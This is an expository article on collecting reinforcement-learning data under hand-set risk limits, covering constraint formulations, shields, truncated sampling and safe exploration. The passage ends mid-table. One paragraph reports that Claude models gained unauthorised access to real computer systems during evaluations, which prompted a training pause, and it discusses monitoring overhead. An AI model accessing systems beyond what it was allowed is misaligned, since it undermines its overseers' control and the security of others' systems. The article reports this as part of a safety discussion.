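# Collecting reinforcement-learning data under hand-set risk limits: what safety costs in samples

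## Why safety-critical systems are told to limit the experience they learn from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. After each step it receives a number that scores the result, and over many steps it shifts towards behaviour that earns higher scores. Most other machine learning starts from a data set already collected, but a reinforcement learner usually has to generate its own. When it controls something heavy, fast or expensive, collecting that data is hazardous, because the system learns which actions cause crashes by taking them.

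Researchers in safe reinforcement learning, and the safety engineers who have to vouch for machines before people use them, have therefore proposed ways to keep this experience within limits that people set beforehand. But a learner that may not go everywhere learns about some things slowly or never, and may need more data to reach the same skill.

### The parts of a learning problem

In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) use the example of a small wheeled vehicle that has to carry goods to a goal. The area contains eight unsafe zones, where lingering may spoil the cargo, and one obstacle, where a collision ends the mission. The *state* consists of the vehicle's 48 range readings, sixteen directions each for the goal, the zones and the obstacle. An *action* is a pair of wheel speeds. The *reward* for each step is proportional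 to the distance gained towards the goal.

A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that the system uses to pick an action in each state. Here it is a neural network with 48 inputs and two outputs. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end. This vehicle's training episodes end at the goal, at a collision or after 500 steps, and this 500-step limit is the *horizon*, H. A *sample* is the record of one step, made up of the state, the action, the reward, the cost and the next state. The team, at the University of York, planned to begin with 500 training episodes, or at most 250,000 samples.

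*Cost* is a number, separate from the reward, that records harm or danger at a step. In their own implementation, Imrie and colleagues combined the two by subtracting 0.1 from the reward for every step inside an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. This is easy to program, but it makes one collision count as much as a hundred steps in an unsafe zone, and progress towards the goal can offset either penalty. The designers also can't tell from the weights how often the trained vehicle will crash, so they have to train it to find out.

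The standard alternative keeps separate accounts. In a *constrained Markov decision process* the learner looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \tau .$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, c is the cost, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over episodes in which the system follows π. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. People choose the threshold τ, and the algorithm must work out how heavily to weigh cost against reward to stay within it.

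The inequality is a *risk constraint*, a limit that people set on some measure of cost. A *violation* can be a policy, an episode or a step that breaks the limit, and the distinction matters. For example, let c be 1 for each step inside an unsafe zone and 0 elsewhere, with τ = 20. A policy that spends 40 steps in the zones in half of its episodes and none in the others has an average cost of 20 per episode, so it satisfies the constraint even though half of its episodes reach twice the threshold.

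*Sample complexity* is the number of samples or episodes that suffices, or is needed, to find a policy within ε of the best with high probability, where "best" means the highest expected reward among the policies that satisfy the constraint. It does not measure accidents or computing time. One learner may hit an obstacle 300 times in 250,000 samples while another hits it twice. An algorithm that solves a large planning problem after every episode may need few samples but many hours of processor time. A claim that a method is "efficient" is therefore unclear unless it specifies whether the method saves samples, accidents or computation. On a physical vehicle that takes ten steps a second, 250,000 samples require about seven hours of driving, plus any repairs, whereas a simulator can produce them as fast as the hardware allows.

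### Where the experience comes from

*Constrained sampling* means collecting experience only with policies or actions that the designers believe respect the risk constraint. That belief has to rest on something known before learning starts, often a *baseline policy* already known to be safe, which is usually an existing controller or a human procedure. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a catalogue of accident risks in machine learning, give the example of a quadcopter, which can explore freely when it is high enough for a person or another controller to have time to rescue it. Engineers who have a model of the machine and a controller they trust can go further and permit a dive, as long as that controller could still pull out of it.

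A *demonstration* is experience recorded while a competent person or controller performs the task. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe learning from demonstrations as off-line and hence safe, because the learner can study the recording without acting. They cite Abbeel and Ng, who derived a helicopter controller from a teacher's flights. Someone still had to fly the helicopter to produce the data, but that person already knew how. Amodei and colleagues suggest that near-optimal demonstrations might remove the need for exploration, or provide a baseline policy from which the learner deviates only slightly. The weakness of this approach is that the recordings lack any states the expert never entered.

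*Random exploration* is the usual default. Under the common rule called epsilon-greedy, the learner picks a random action with a small fixed probability, epsilon, and otherwise takes the action that looks best so far. (This epsilon is unrelated to the ε of sample complexity.) The rule requires no expert, model or prior knowledge of the task. García and Fernández object that random exploration wastes a great deal of time in regions irrelevant to the task and can lead the system into states where it damages itself or its surroundings.

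### A safe policy and a safe way of getting one

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning in problems where it is important to respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". An engineer can meet the learning and deployment requirements separately. Safe deployment means that the finished policy keeps the vehicle within its limits once real goods are on board. For data collection to be safe, every policy the learner runs during training, including the clumsy early ones, must also keep within those limits.

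Imrie and colleagues at York required only the finished policy to be safe. Their requirements limit collisions and time in unsafe zones during missions, but training episodes could end in a collision. These collisions damaged no equipment because the vehicle and obstacle were both simulated. To support exploration, the team also let episodes run to 500 steps, although the vehicle's energy lasts for 250.

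Safe data can also produce an unsafe policy. A policy that copies recordings of an expert driving without any violations may still crash when a slippery floor puts it somewhere the expert never was.

A constrained Markov decision process specifies the policy that the learner should end up with, but does not keep the learner safe during training. A learner that does not yet know where the unsafe zones are cannot avoid them, so it may break the limit many times in early episodes before reaching a policy that respects it. Protecting those episodes requires additional methods and knowledge.

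Which demand applies depends mostly on where the samples come from. Violations in a simulator waste only time, so only the finished policy's safety matters there. On hardware, or with people nearby, safety during training matters too. García and Fernández illustrate this with a 2009 helicopter-control competition that scored performance after the learning phase, whereas a real robot that learns while it operates suffers the damage from each crash.

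### Who recommends what

The advice to gather experience only within written risk limits combines ideas from machine-learning researchers and assurance engineers. None of the works discussed here states all of it as a single rule.

Amodei and colleagues argue against unguarded exploration because exploring means taking actions whose consequences the learner does not understand well. Such actions can crash a robot helicopter, whereas in an Atari game they at worst lower the score. The usual exploration methods choose actions at random or treat untried ones as promising, so they make no attempt to avoid danger. They think more sophisticated exploration could be worse, because following a bad plan consistently over many steps may do more harm than acting at random.

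Amodei and colleagues concede that engineers often avoid the dangers of exploration by hard-coding safe behaviour. For example, when a helicopter comes too close to the ground, a fixed routine overrides the learned policy and makes it climb. This works well if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance, but Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could compile such a list for a power grid or a search-and-rescue robot. They offer research directions rather than instructions for practitioners. These include demonstrations, simulation, exploration inside a region known to be safe, and human approval of doubtful actions. They acknowledge difficulties, for instance that a human supervisor may face too many exploratory actions, or face them too fast to judge.

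García and Fernández, whose survey appeared a year earlier, found most exploration methods "blind to the risk of actions". They sort the remedies into two families. Some researchers change what the learner optimises, as in the constrained criterion in the formula above. Others keep the objective and change how the learner explores, using outside knowledge or a measure of risk. The survey describes these methods but does not require anyone to use them.

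Safety engineers use an *assurance case* to convince sceptical outsiders that a system is acceptable for a given use in a given setting. It is a structured argument backed by evidence, and is often called a safety case when the claim is about safety. Imrie and colleagues adapted AMLAS, an existing method for building such arguments about machine-learning components, to reinforcement learning and called the result AMLAS-RL. Under AMLAS, engineers check a data set for relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. A reinforcement learner has no data set to check in advance, so under AMLAS-RL the team writes a training plan instead. The plan covers matters such as the choice of simulator, how episodes run and end, and what records of progress the team will keep. Separate plans cover internal testing and independent verification.

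The data properties then apply to the combined space of states and actions. The simulator must reproduce real dynamics and adequately cover the operating environment, and the training plan must encourage exploration and revisit states where appropriate. These requirements concern breadth and do not limit how dangerous the exploration can be.

The Safety Critical Systems Club, a professional network for safety engineers, published a longer list of objectives in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2022). Objective COM1-1 reads "Data is acquired and controlled appropriately." For reinforcement learning, the club's working group applies this to the link between the learner and its environment. The group considers it a notable challenge to explore the combined state-action space properly, especially where rewards vary by chance, because the learner then has to repeat the same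 action in the same state several times. It adds that methods with guarantees about this exploration may help, especially if learning continues in service.

These passages are examples, not prescriptions, and the group expects users to justify what "appropriate" means in their own case. It does not yet regard the objectives as proven through use. The passage on COM1-1 comes closest to setting a limit when it discusses systems that keep learning in operation. For these, the group suggests safeguards that accept new data only if they resemble what the system has encountered before, so that the range widens gradually. Such a filter restricts what the system learns from but does not stop it from doing something dangerous.

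### Why safety and coverage pull against each other

The researchers warn against danger, while the assurance engineers push for *coverage*, which is how fully the collected data include the states a good policy would reach and the actions it would take. Both requests are reasonable, but they conflict wherever a good policy has to pass close to danger.

Suppose that the quickest way to the goal is through a narrow gap beside the obstacle, and that the designers will accept this route if the vehicle crashes on at most one pass in a hundred. To be 95 per cent confident of that from independent trials alone, they need 299 passes without a crash, since 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05. If the true rate is five in a hundred, the first crash comes on average at the twentieth pass. A learner under a tight risk constraint may not make these passes. It has to approach the gap gradually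 from the open side, at distances and speeds whose outcome it can already predict. Each of these cautious samples gives only a little information about the gap, so the learner needs more of them.

The York vehicle is a small example of how performance can worsen near danger. After training on random layouts, it met its requirements in tests on random layouts. The verification team then ran 250 trials in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. Average time in the unsafe zones rose from about 15.5 steps to 23.5, over the limit of 20, and the vehicle completed 57.6 per cent of missions, under the required 60. The increase of about half in time spent in the unsafe zones looks more serious than the shortfall in completed missions, which is weak evidence because the standard error with 250 trials is about three percentage points.

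Imrie and colleagues advise going back to revise the training and testing plans. The obvious revision is to add more episodes that begin beside the obstacle, but a risk limit would restrict that experience. In simulation, the team can collect as much of it as it likes. However, Amodei and colleagues expect that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, since simulators cannot capture many complex situations perfectly, and Imrie and colleagues also allow for fine-tuning on the physical machine.

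Still, the conflict is only partial. A good policy never visits most of the states in which a machine damages itself, so data from those states add little to coverage in the sense used here. A limit that keeps the learner out of them may save samples, if García and Fernández are right about how much time random exploration wastes. The limits that greatly increase the number of samples needed are those that block states a good policy would visit.

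Developers of language models faced a version of this problem in 2026 with agents trained by reinforcement learning to use software tools. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, with full safety cases as the longer-term aim. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which covers the company's own two-week pause that summer, puts the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute monitored. Anthropic described its overhead in time and staff.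 Neither company's account of its pause gives the overhead in samples.

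## How a risk constraint is written down

To write a risk constraint, people decide what counts as cost, which measure of that cost to limit, and where to set the threshold. Each decision changes which policies a learner may try, and therefore which data it can collect.

### What counts as cost

The York vehicle's designers chose to measure harm by counting steps within 0.2 units of the centre of an unsafe zone, and to treat a collision as a separate event. This gives each step a cost of 1 or 0. A graded cost could rise towards the centre of the zone, but someone would have to know how the harm grows. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) prefer yes-or-no costs when people supply the judgements, because people find them more intuitive and answer less consistently when asked for numbers.

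A constrained Markov decision process can have several costs, each with its own threshold, such as one cost for collisions and another for time in the zones.

### Four measures

Let $C=\sum_{t=1}^{H}c(s_t,a_t)$ be the total cost of one episode. The usual constraint, familiar from the constrained Markov decision process, limits its average, the *expected total cost*:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]\le\tau .$$

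In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) say constraints on average total cost are popular because they have the same form as the reward objective. Both are averages of sums over steps. An algorithm can therefore subtract λ times the cost from the reward, solve an ordinary learning problem, and raise λ whenever the average cost is above the limit τ.

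A *limit at every step* allows no averaging:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[c(s_t,a_t)\le b\big]=1\quad\text{for every } t .$$

The bound b can vary with t. Researchers have used this form for planetary exploration and medical treatment, where they want the limit to hold during learning too. A weaker version limits only the average cost at each step, so it can still allow a high cost on rare occasions.

A *chance constraint* limits how often an episode goes badly:

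$$\mathbb{P}_\pi[C>d\,]\le\delta .$$

People choose the cost d that an episode should not exceed and the share δ of episodes that may exceed it. Wachi and colleagues discuss the case where cost counts visits to unsafe states and d is zero, so that δ limits the probability of ever entering one. This probability is hard to optimise directly, so some researchers instead limit the expected number of unsafe steps to δ. This is sufficient because the probability of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected number.

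*Conditional value at risk* is the mean cost of the worst share α of episodes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}q_C(u)\,du\;\le\;\tau .$$

Here $q_C(u)$ is the u-quantile, the smallest cost that at least a fraction u of episodes do not exceed. The formula gives the mean cost when α = 1 and approaches the cost of the worst episode as α shrinks toward 0.

### One policy, different verdicts

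Suppose a team runs one policy for 100 episodes. Ninety-five cost nothing and five cost 40 each.

| What the team limits | Limit | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost per episode | 5 | 2 | passes |
| Share of episodes costing more than 10 | 1% | 5% | fails |
| Mean cost of the worst 5% of episodes | 25 | 40 | fails |

The episode totals are not enough to determine whether the policy stays within a limit at every step. If each bad episode consists of 40 steps with a cost of 1 each, the policy meets a per-step limit of 1 but exceeds a limit of 0. If the entire cost of 40 comes from one step, the policy exceeds both limits.

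The share of episodes with a cost above 10 does not measure how far they exceed 10. If the five bad episodes each had a cost of 400 instead of 40, the share would still be 5 per cent, but the mean of the worst 5 per cent would rise to 400. Conditional value at risk depends on α. The worst 10 per cent of the original episodes include five with zero cost, so their mean is 20, which is within the limit of 25.

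The example also shows how strict the substitute for a chance constraint can be. Suppose the 40 is a count of unsafe steps, and the designers allow unsafe steps in at most 5 per cent of episodes. The policy just meets this limit, but it averages 2 unsafe steps per episode, and the substitute allows an average of only 0.05. A learner under the substitute would have to reject a policy the designers would accept, along with the data it would have produced.

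Limits on rare events also take more data to check. With 100 episodes, the mean of the worst 5 per cent is computed from only five. If five of the 100 episodes are bad, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate of bad episodes is about 1.6 to 11.3 per cent.

### Limiting the worst half of episodes

*Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) describes worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), an algorithm built around conditional value at risk. One neural network, the actor, picks actions, and other networks, the critics, estimate the reward and the cost that will follow. WCSAC's safety critic estimates the whole distribution of future cost, rather than only the average as an ordinary safety critic does. The algorithm uses this distribution to compute the mean cost over the worst share α of outcomes. It increases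 the weight on safety when that mean exceeds the threshold and decreases it otherwise.

Yang and colleagues compared limiting the mean cost of all episodes with limiting the mean cost of the worst half. They used simulated robots that navigate among hazards, with a cost of 1 for each unsafe interaction. In a task called PointGoal, the limit was 25 per episode. When the algorithm limited the overall mean, the final policies averaged a cost of 23.4, but the worst half of their episodes averaged 28.7. Limiting the worst half instead reduced that figure to 22.6, but also reduced the average total reward from 15.5 to 9.2. Both versions trained on 4.5 million samples, so the experiment does not show whether more samples would have recovered the lost reward.

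A well-chosen risk measure still fails if the learner estimates it badly. Another version of WCSAC modeled costs as a bell curve. In PointGoal, it was supposed to keep the cost in the worst half of cases to 25, but that cost finished at 38.3. Yang and colleagues suspect that the estimated cost had settled below the threshold while the real cost was still above it, so the algorithm stopped optimizing for safety. They add that no version of WCSAC can ensure safety during training.

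### Where the York thresholds came from

In the vehicle example, Imrie and colleagues take the main threshold from a hazard and operability study, in which a team works through the ways a system could deviate from its intended behaviour. The study found that a total of around 20 timesteps in unsafe zones during a mission could put the goods at substantial risk. Collisions matter because retrieving a damaged vehicle endangers people, and the collision requirement contains the number 0.1. The vehicle must also have a probability of at least 0.6 of reaching its goal before its energy runs out, which rules out a policy of staying parked in a clear spot. Imrie and colleagues tie the 20 timesteps to a specific harm, but they do not derive the 0.1 or the 0.6.

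The 20-step limit is written to apply to each mission, but in testing the team compared it with the *average* over missions, which makes it a limit on expected total cost. The average of 15.5 steps doesn't show how many missions went over 20. If harm begins at about 20 steps, a chance constraint with d = 20 would fit the hazard study better, though someone would then have to choose δ.

The requirement that the vehicle must not hit the obstacle "on any mission with probability of 0.1" is ambiguous. Read literally, it requires only that the vehicle avoid the obstacle one time in ten. "Any mission" could also cover a whole series, so that the chance of even one collision in, say, 100 missions may not exceed 0.1, which allows about one collision in 950 missions. The team evidently meant a collision on at most one mission in ten, since their later formal check caps the probability at 0.1.

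These readings would lead to very different training, because a learner allowed to crash on one mission in ten can keep practising routes close to the obstacle, while one allowed to crash on one in 950 has to give most of them up. The team would need 29 crash-free trials to be 95 per cent confident of meeting the lenient limit, and more than 2,800 for the strict one. The York vehicle collided in 5.4 per cent of the general verification trials, which is within the lenient limit but about fifty times the strict one.

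The paper has two further errors. The printed formal check swaps the labels for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so it requires a collision in at least 60 per cent of missions. The printed reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, so anyone who programmed it as printed would add 10 to the vehicle's reward for a crash. The vehicle in the reported results seeks the goal, so the team's code was presumably right.

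### How hand-set limits fail

A hazard study covers only the hazards that somebody thinks of. Imrie and colleagues imagine a vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries the goods. None of the three requirements mentions direction of travel, so every sample would record zero cost for reversing, and more training data would not help.

Sometimes the designers know the hazard but measure it poorly. The unsafe zones stand for unspecified dangers such as radiation or magnetism. If the danger is radiation that grows stronger towards the centre, counting steps can favour the wrong route. A quick drive through the middle may take fewer steps than a slow one along the edge but give the goods a larger dose.

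A threshold can also be impossible to meet. If a random starting position can fall inside an unsafe zone and the designers allow no unsafe steps, every policy breaks the limit. An algorithm that raises λ while cost exceeds the threshold will then keep raising it until the reward hardly matters. Designers may not foresee this, because they often don't know the lowest achievable cost until the learner has gathered data. A threshold barely above that minimum is feasible but leaves little slack, so the learner needs more samples.

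A feasible threshold may still be so tight that the learner never tries useful actions. In *CarButton*, the hardest task Yang and colleagues used, a learner with no constraint earned an average reward of 21.4 at an average cost of 201. The three methods that met the cost threshold of 25, or came close, earned rewards between 0.5 and 1.4.

The air-hockey experiments in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggest that a tight limit can delay safety too. The learner had to estimate the constraint from its own experience. With a small fixed threshold, it explored little, so it estimated the constraint poorly and took longer to become safe. A large fixed threshold avoided this problem but led to more violations. The paper's solution was to start with a high threshold and lower it during training. This is sensible in a simulator, but on hardware it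 allows the most danger early in training, when the policy is worst.

*Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) proves that the same trade-off between danger and reward holds when thresholds are uncertain. Pessimistic estimates lead to fewer violations but more lost reward than optimistic ones.

### Inferring the constraint from demonstrations

Some researchers try to avoid these failures by learning the constraint from people who already respect it. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) includes a compact formula for the idea:

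$$\hat c=\arg\max_{c}\;\big[J(\pi,c)-J(\pi_E,c)\big].$$

$J(\pi,c)$ is the expected total of cost $c$ under policy $\pi$, $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, and $\pi$ is the policy of a learner with the same known reward as the expert. The algorithm searches for the cost function that best separates the two policies. If the learner keeps crossing a patch of floor that the expert always avoids, the patch is probably forbidden. The learner then trains again under the inferred constraint.

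Methods that infer a constraint need to find out what the reward-seeking learner would do. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) points out that most of these methods explore online and may break the real constraint while inferring it. Offline versions avoid this but still use recordings from policies that may have violated the constraint.

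Zhang and colleagues learn constraints from safe demonstrations alone. They fit a model of the machine's motion to the expert's recordings, then use it to generate nearby paths that would have earned more reward. An optimal expert would have taken those paths if they were allowed, so the algorithm treats them as violations, although no machine ever drives them. In simulated robot tasks, they report more accurate constraints and safer policies than earlier offline methods. In their main setting, the method needs a known reward and locally optimal experts. If an expert avoids a corridor out of habit, the algorithm would presumably learn that the corridor is forbidden.

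Lindner, Chen and colleagues' *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2024) gives a safety guarantee without either requirement. If two policies each keep their expected total cost below τ, picking one of them at random before each episode also keeps it below τ, because the average cost of the mixture lies between the two. Lindner and colleagues therefore describe each demonstration by its average features, such as speed and position, and let the learner use any policy whose average features are a mixture of the demonstrated ones. This guarantees safety if the demonstrations are safe, the true costs are weighted sums of the chosen features, and the averages are accurate.

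In a simulated road junction, their method needed around 200 synthetic demonstrations before it produced policies with high reward. With fewer, the set of permitted policies was sometimes so small that the optimiser found no policy in it, and the car waited at the junction by default. Methods that inferred a reward instead of a constraint mostly avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and distances to other cars. The guarantee covers only expected total cost. It does not limit the cost of the worst 5 per cent of episodes, because two policies with the same average features can spread their costs differently over episodes.

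*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) presents a method that learns from demonstrations how safe each state is, including states the expert never visited, and uses this to train a policy. The method does not recover the constraint itself. Training may not require the constraint, but without it an assurance engineer has no written limit to inspect.

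### Inferring the constraint from feedback

People can also judge the learner's own behaviour. In the method of Chirra and colleagues, an evaluator reviews recordings of the learner and marks each segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. A classifier then infers which states were unsafe. People still set the threshold by hand. To reduce the evaluator's work, the algorithm shows only recordings with enough unfamiliar states. In one comparison, this required about 1,950 queries on average.

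In 7 of 11 benchmark tasks, the final policies trained with this learned cost earned at least about 80 per cent of the reward of the best run with the true cost. Errors in the learned cost tend to be overcautious, because a harmless state that often appears in the same segments as a dangerous one gets the same label. Shorter segments reduce the error but take more of the evaluator's time, and the hardest tasks needed a label for every step. A script with access to the true cost supplied all the labels, so the experiments do not show how human mistakes would affect the method.

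Comparisons are easier to give than labels, but they can lead to the opposite error. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, examine the Bradley–Terry model, the standard way to turn judgements of the form "this episode was safer than that one" into scores. It recovers the order of episodes well but estimates the distances between them poorly. In the 100-episode example, a model could rank the five bad episodes correctly and still score each at 4 instead of 40. The estimated mean would then be 0.2 instead of 2, and a policy that breaks a limit of 1 would appear to satisfy it.

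Li and colleagues correct for this by training the model to score unsafe episodes above a positive margin rather than just above zero. They prove that this gives high costs more weight than the same training without the margin. They do not prove that the resulting costs are the right size, and someone has to choose the margin in addition to the other settings.

Feedback of this kind also comes late for safe data collection, because the evaluator judges what the learner has already done and the classifier needs examples of unsafe behaviour to learn from. In the driving simulations of Chirra and colleagues, the untrained policy was so dangerous that an evaluator would have marked every long segment unsafe. On a real road, those segments would have been accidents or near misses.

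## How sampling is kept inside the constraint

Suppose a control panel has two unmarked switches. One moves the machine towards its goal and the other wrecks it, and no sensor reading shows which is which. If a learning rule tries the left switch first with probability p, the machine is wrecked with probability p when the left switch is fatal and 1 − p when the right one is. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more, so no rule can guarantee better than even odds of survival on both versions of the panel. With ten such panels in a row, for any rule there is some arrangement that gives the machine at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving.

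More data cannot help, because the only informative sample is the accident itself. The learner could leave both switches alone, but that is safe only if the designers already know that waiting does no harm, and waiting is harmful for a drone in the air. *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, 2023) states, without giving an argument, that nobody can ensure safety during training without prior knowledge, and the example of the two switches shows why.

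### What the designers must know beforehand

Prior knowledge comes in several forms:

- a baseline policy, together with its *baseline margin* κ, the distance by which its expected cost stays below the threshold
- a model of how the machine moves, with a bound on the model's error
- a smoothness constant, which says how quickly danger can change from one place to the next
- a starting set of states or policies that are safe
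- the full set of safe actions in every state, which is the most demanding

Most methods need two or three of these. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), a method for learning on physical systems, assumes a starting set of safe policies and suggests that designers could get one from a simulator or recorded demonstrations. Every guarantee below depends on such knowledge being correct.

### Replacing unsafe actions

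A *shield* is a program between the learner and the machine. It checks each action the learner proposes, and the machine carries out either that action or a substitute from a trusted backup controller. Engineers only have to verify the backup, which can be very simple, so the learned policy can be a neural network that nobody can verify.

The check has to look further than the next step, because a vehicle driving fast towards a wall can be unharmed but already unable to stop. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, therefore test whether the backup could still rescue the machine after the proposed action. In their method, the designer supplies a backup that pushes the machine back towards a resting point in proportion to how far it has strayed. The designer also supplies an *invariant set*, a region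 around that point which the machine never leaves while the backup is in control.

The algorithm fits its own model of the machine to the data as they come in, instead of using one supplied by the designers. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives each prediction an error estimate, which is larger where data are scarce. Before every step, the algorithm predicts where the proposed action would lead, and then where the backup would take the machine over the next N steps. Each prediction is an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with probability 1 − ε_t. If all the ellipsoids lie in the safe region and the last lies in the invariant set, the machine carries out the learner's action. Otherwise, the backup acts.

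The small error probabilities add up over an episode. With ε_t at one in 10,000 and episodes of 1,000 steps, at least 90 per cent of episodes are guaranteed to stay safe, which is a chance constraint with δ = 0.1. Checking each action by simulating random outcomes instead would require about 46,000 simulations per check at a tolerance of one in 10,000, according to the formula Goodall and Belardinelli quote. (They print this number for a tolerance of one in 100,000, where the formula gives 460,000.) The ellipsoids take the same computing time at any tolerance.

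How well the shield works depends on how accurate the model is. Goodall and Belardinelli report temporary violations early in training, before the model's error estimates had become accurate. So the method protects the learner least at the start, unless someone has already collected enough data to fit the model.

A shield can also be so cautious that the learner never acts. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the shield intervened at every step. The robot scored 1,000, the reward for staying upright through a 1,000-step episode without going anywhere. It committed no violations, but every sample came from the backup controller operating near its resting point. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the backup controller and the small invariant set they could verify for it.

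A shield generally keeps states from which the backup could not recover out of the data. It also complicates the logging of actions. Suppose the York vehicle's learner proposes to steer left, into the obstacle, and a shield steers right. If the log pairs "left" with the harmless result, training will teach the learner that left is safe there, and any model fitted to the log will be wrong. Pairing "right" with the result would make the model correct, but many training methods assume that the learner chose every logged action, so they would attribute to it a decision it almost never makes. Logging both actions and marking the replaced ones allows either to be used in training.

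Goodall and Belardinelli avoid the problem by using the real data only to fit the model and to provide starting points. The policy trains on short simulated runs inside the model, with no shield, so the learner chooses every action. A simulated run ends at the first unsafe state and earns no further reward. The learner can therefore make mistakes at no risk, but in dangerous regions the model extrapolates from data collected elsewhere. The resulting policy was still unsafe when the researchers ran it without the shield, so anyone who deploys it has to deploy the shield too.

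### Drawing only safe actions

Many shields, often called safety filters, replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one instead of using a separate backup controller. This is called projection. Suttle, Sharma and colleagues (2024) argue in *Sampling-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that projection keeps the machine safe but removes any guarantee that learning will converge.

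For example, a learner might draw its steering angle from a bell curve centred on straight ahead, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, when an obstacle requires it to steer at least 5 degrees to the right. Projection moves each unsafe draw to the nearest safe angle, so 69 per cent of the draws become exactly 5 degrees. Most samples from that spot then test the same action, at the edge of the safe set, but the learner adjusts its policy as if it had tried a range of angles.

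Suttle and colleagues cut the forbidden part off the distribution and rescale what is left:

$$\pi^{C}(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(C(s)\mid s)}\ \text{ if } a\in C(s),\qquad 0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

C(s) is the set of safe actions in state s, and the denominator is the probability that the original policy picks one of them, which is 0.31 in the steering example. The simplest way to sample from π^C is to draw from π repeatedly until a safe action comes up. That takes about three draws here. The machine never carries out the discarded actions, so they add some computing time but no samples.

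Truncation helps because of how these learners improve. They make an action more or less likely by following the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, and for a truncated policy

$$\nabla\log\pi^{C}(a\mid s)=\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)-\nabla\log\pi(C(s)\mid s).$$

The last term accounts for the cut, so the learner improves the same policy that generated the data. The log needs no correction because it contains no replacement actions. Suttle and colleagues prove that training converges to a policy that no small change can improve, though a very different policy may be better.

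Suttle and colleagues tested projection and truncation on a simulated quadcopter that had to fly round an obstacle. A formula limited its acceleration more strictly the closer it came to the obstacle and the faster it approached. The learner with projection stayed safe and reached the goal when the obstacle was absent or far away, but failed when the obstacle stood directly in its path. Suttle and colleagues suspect that it kept learning the straight route while projection kept pushing it off that route. The learner with truncation also stayed safe, and it found a way round. However, it drew its actions from a different family of distributions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of projection. Similarly, As and colleagues say that safety filters in general can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration.

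Truncation requires knowing C(s) for every state the machine may enter. Even then, the sampler may use only part of C(s). For the quadcopter, Suttle and colleagues replaced the true safe set with the largest rectangle that fits inside it, because rectangles are easy to sample from. As a result, safe actions outside the rectangle never appear in the data.

### Growing a safe region

Designers who cannot list the safe actions may still know a small safe region from which the learner can explore outwards. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, present an algorithm that explores this way, CoLSAFE-MDP, and test it on a simulated Mars rover. It starts with a map and the result of every move, but no information on how steep the ground is outside a few safe starting cells. Each visit to a cell yields a noisy measurement. The designers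 also supply the smoothness constant L, the most that the measured quantity can change per unit of distance.

For slopes, the rule for adding a cell is

$$(\text{highest plausible slope at a certified cell}) + L\times(\text{distance to the new cell})\;\le\;\text{limit}.$$

The rover must also be able to enter the new cell from the certified region and return to it. A hollow with a gentle floor but steep sides fails this test because the rover could not climb out.

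A grid of twelve cells is small enough to work by hand. The slope limit is 30 degrees, and the slope changes by at most 8 degrees per cell. Each reading is accurate to within 2 degrees, and for simplicity it counts only for its own cell and happens to equal the true slope. A reading r then certifies the cells beside it if r + 2 + 8 ≤ 30, or r ≤ 20. Certifying a diagonal neighbour, 1.4 cells away, would require a reading below 17, and no cell here is that flat. The rover starts at A1 and moves sideways, up or down.

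| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18° (start) | 19° (round 1) | 20° (round 2) | 21° (round 3) |
| 2 | 24° (round 1) | 26° (round 2) | 25° (round 3) | 24° |
| 3 | 27° | 33° | 31° | 26° |

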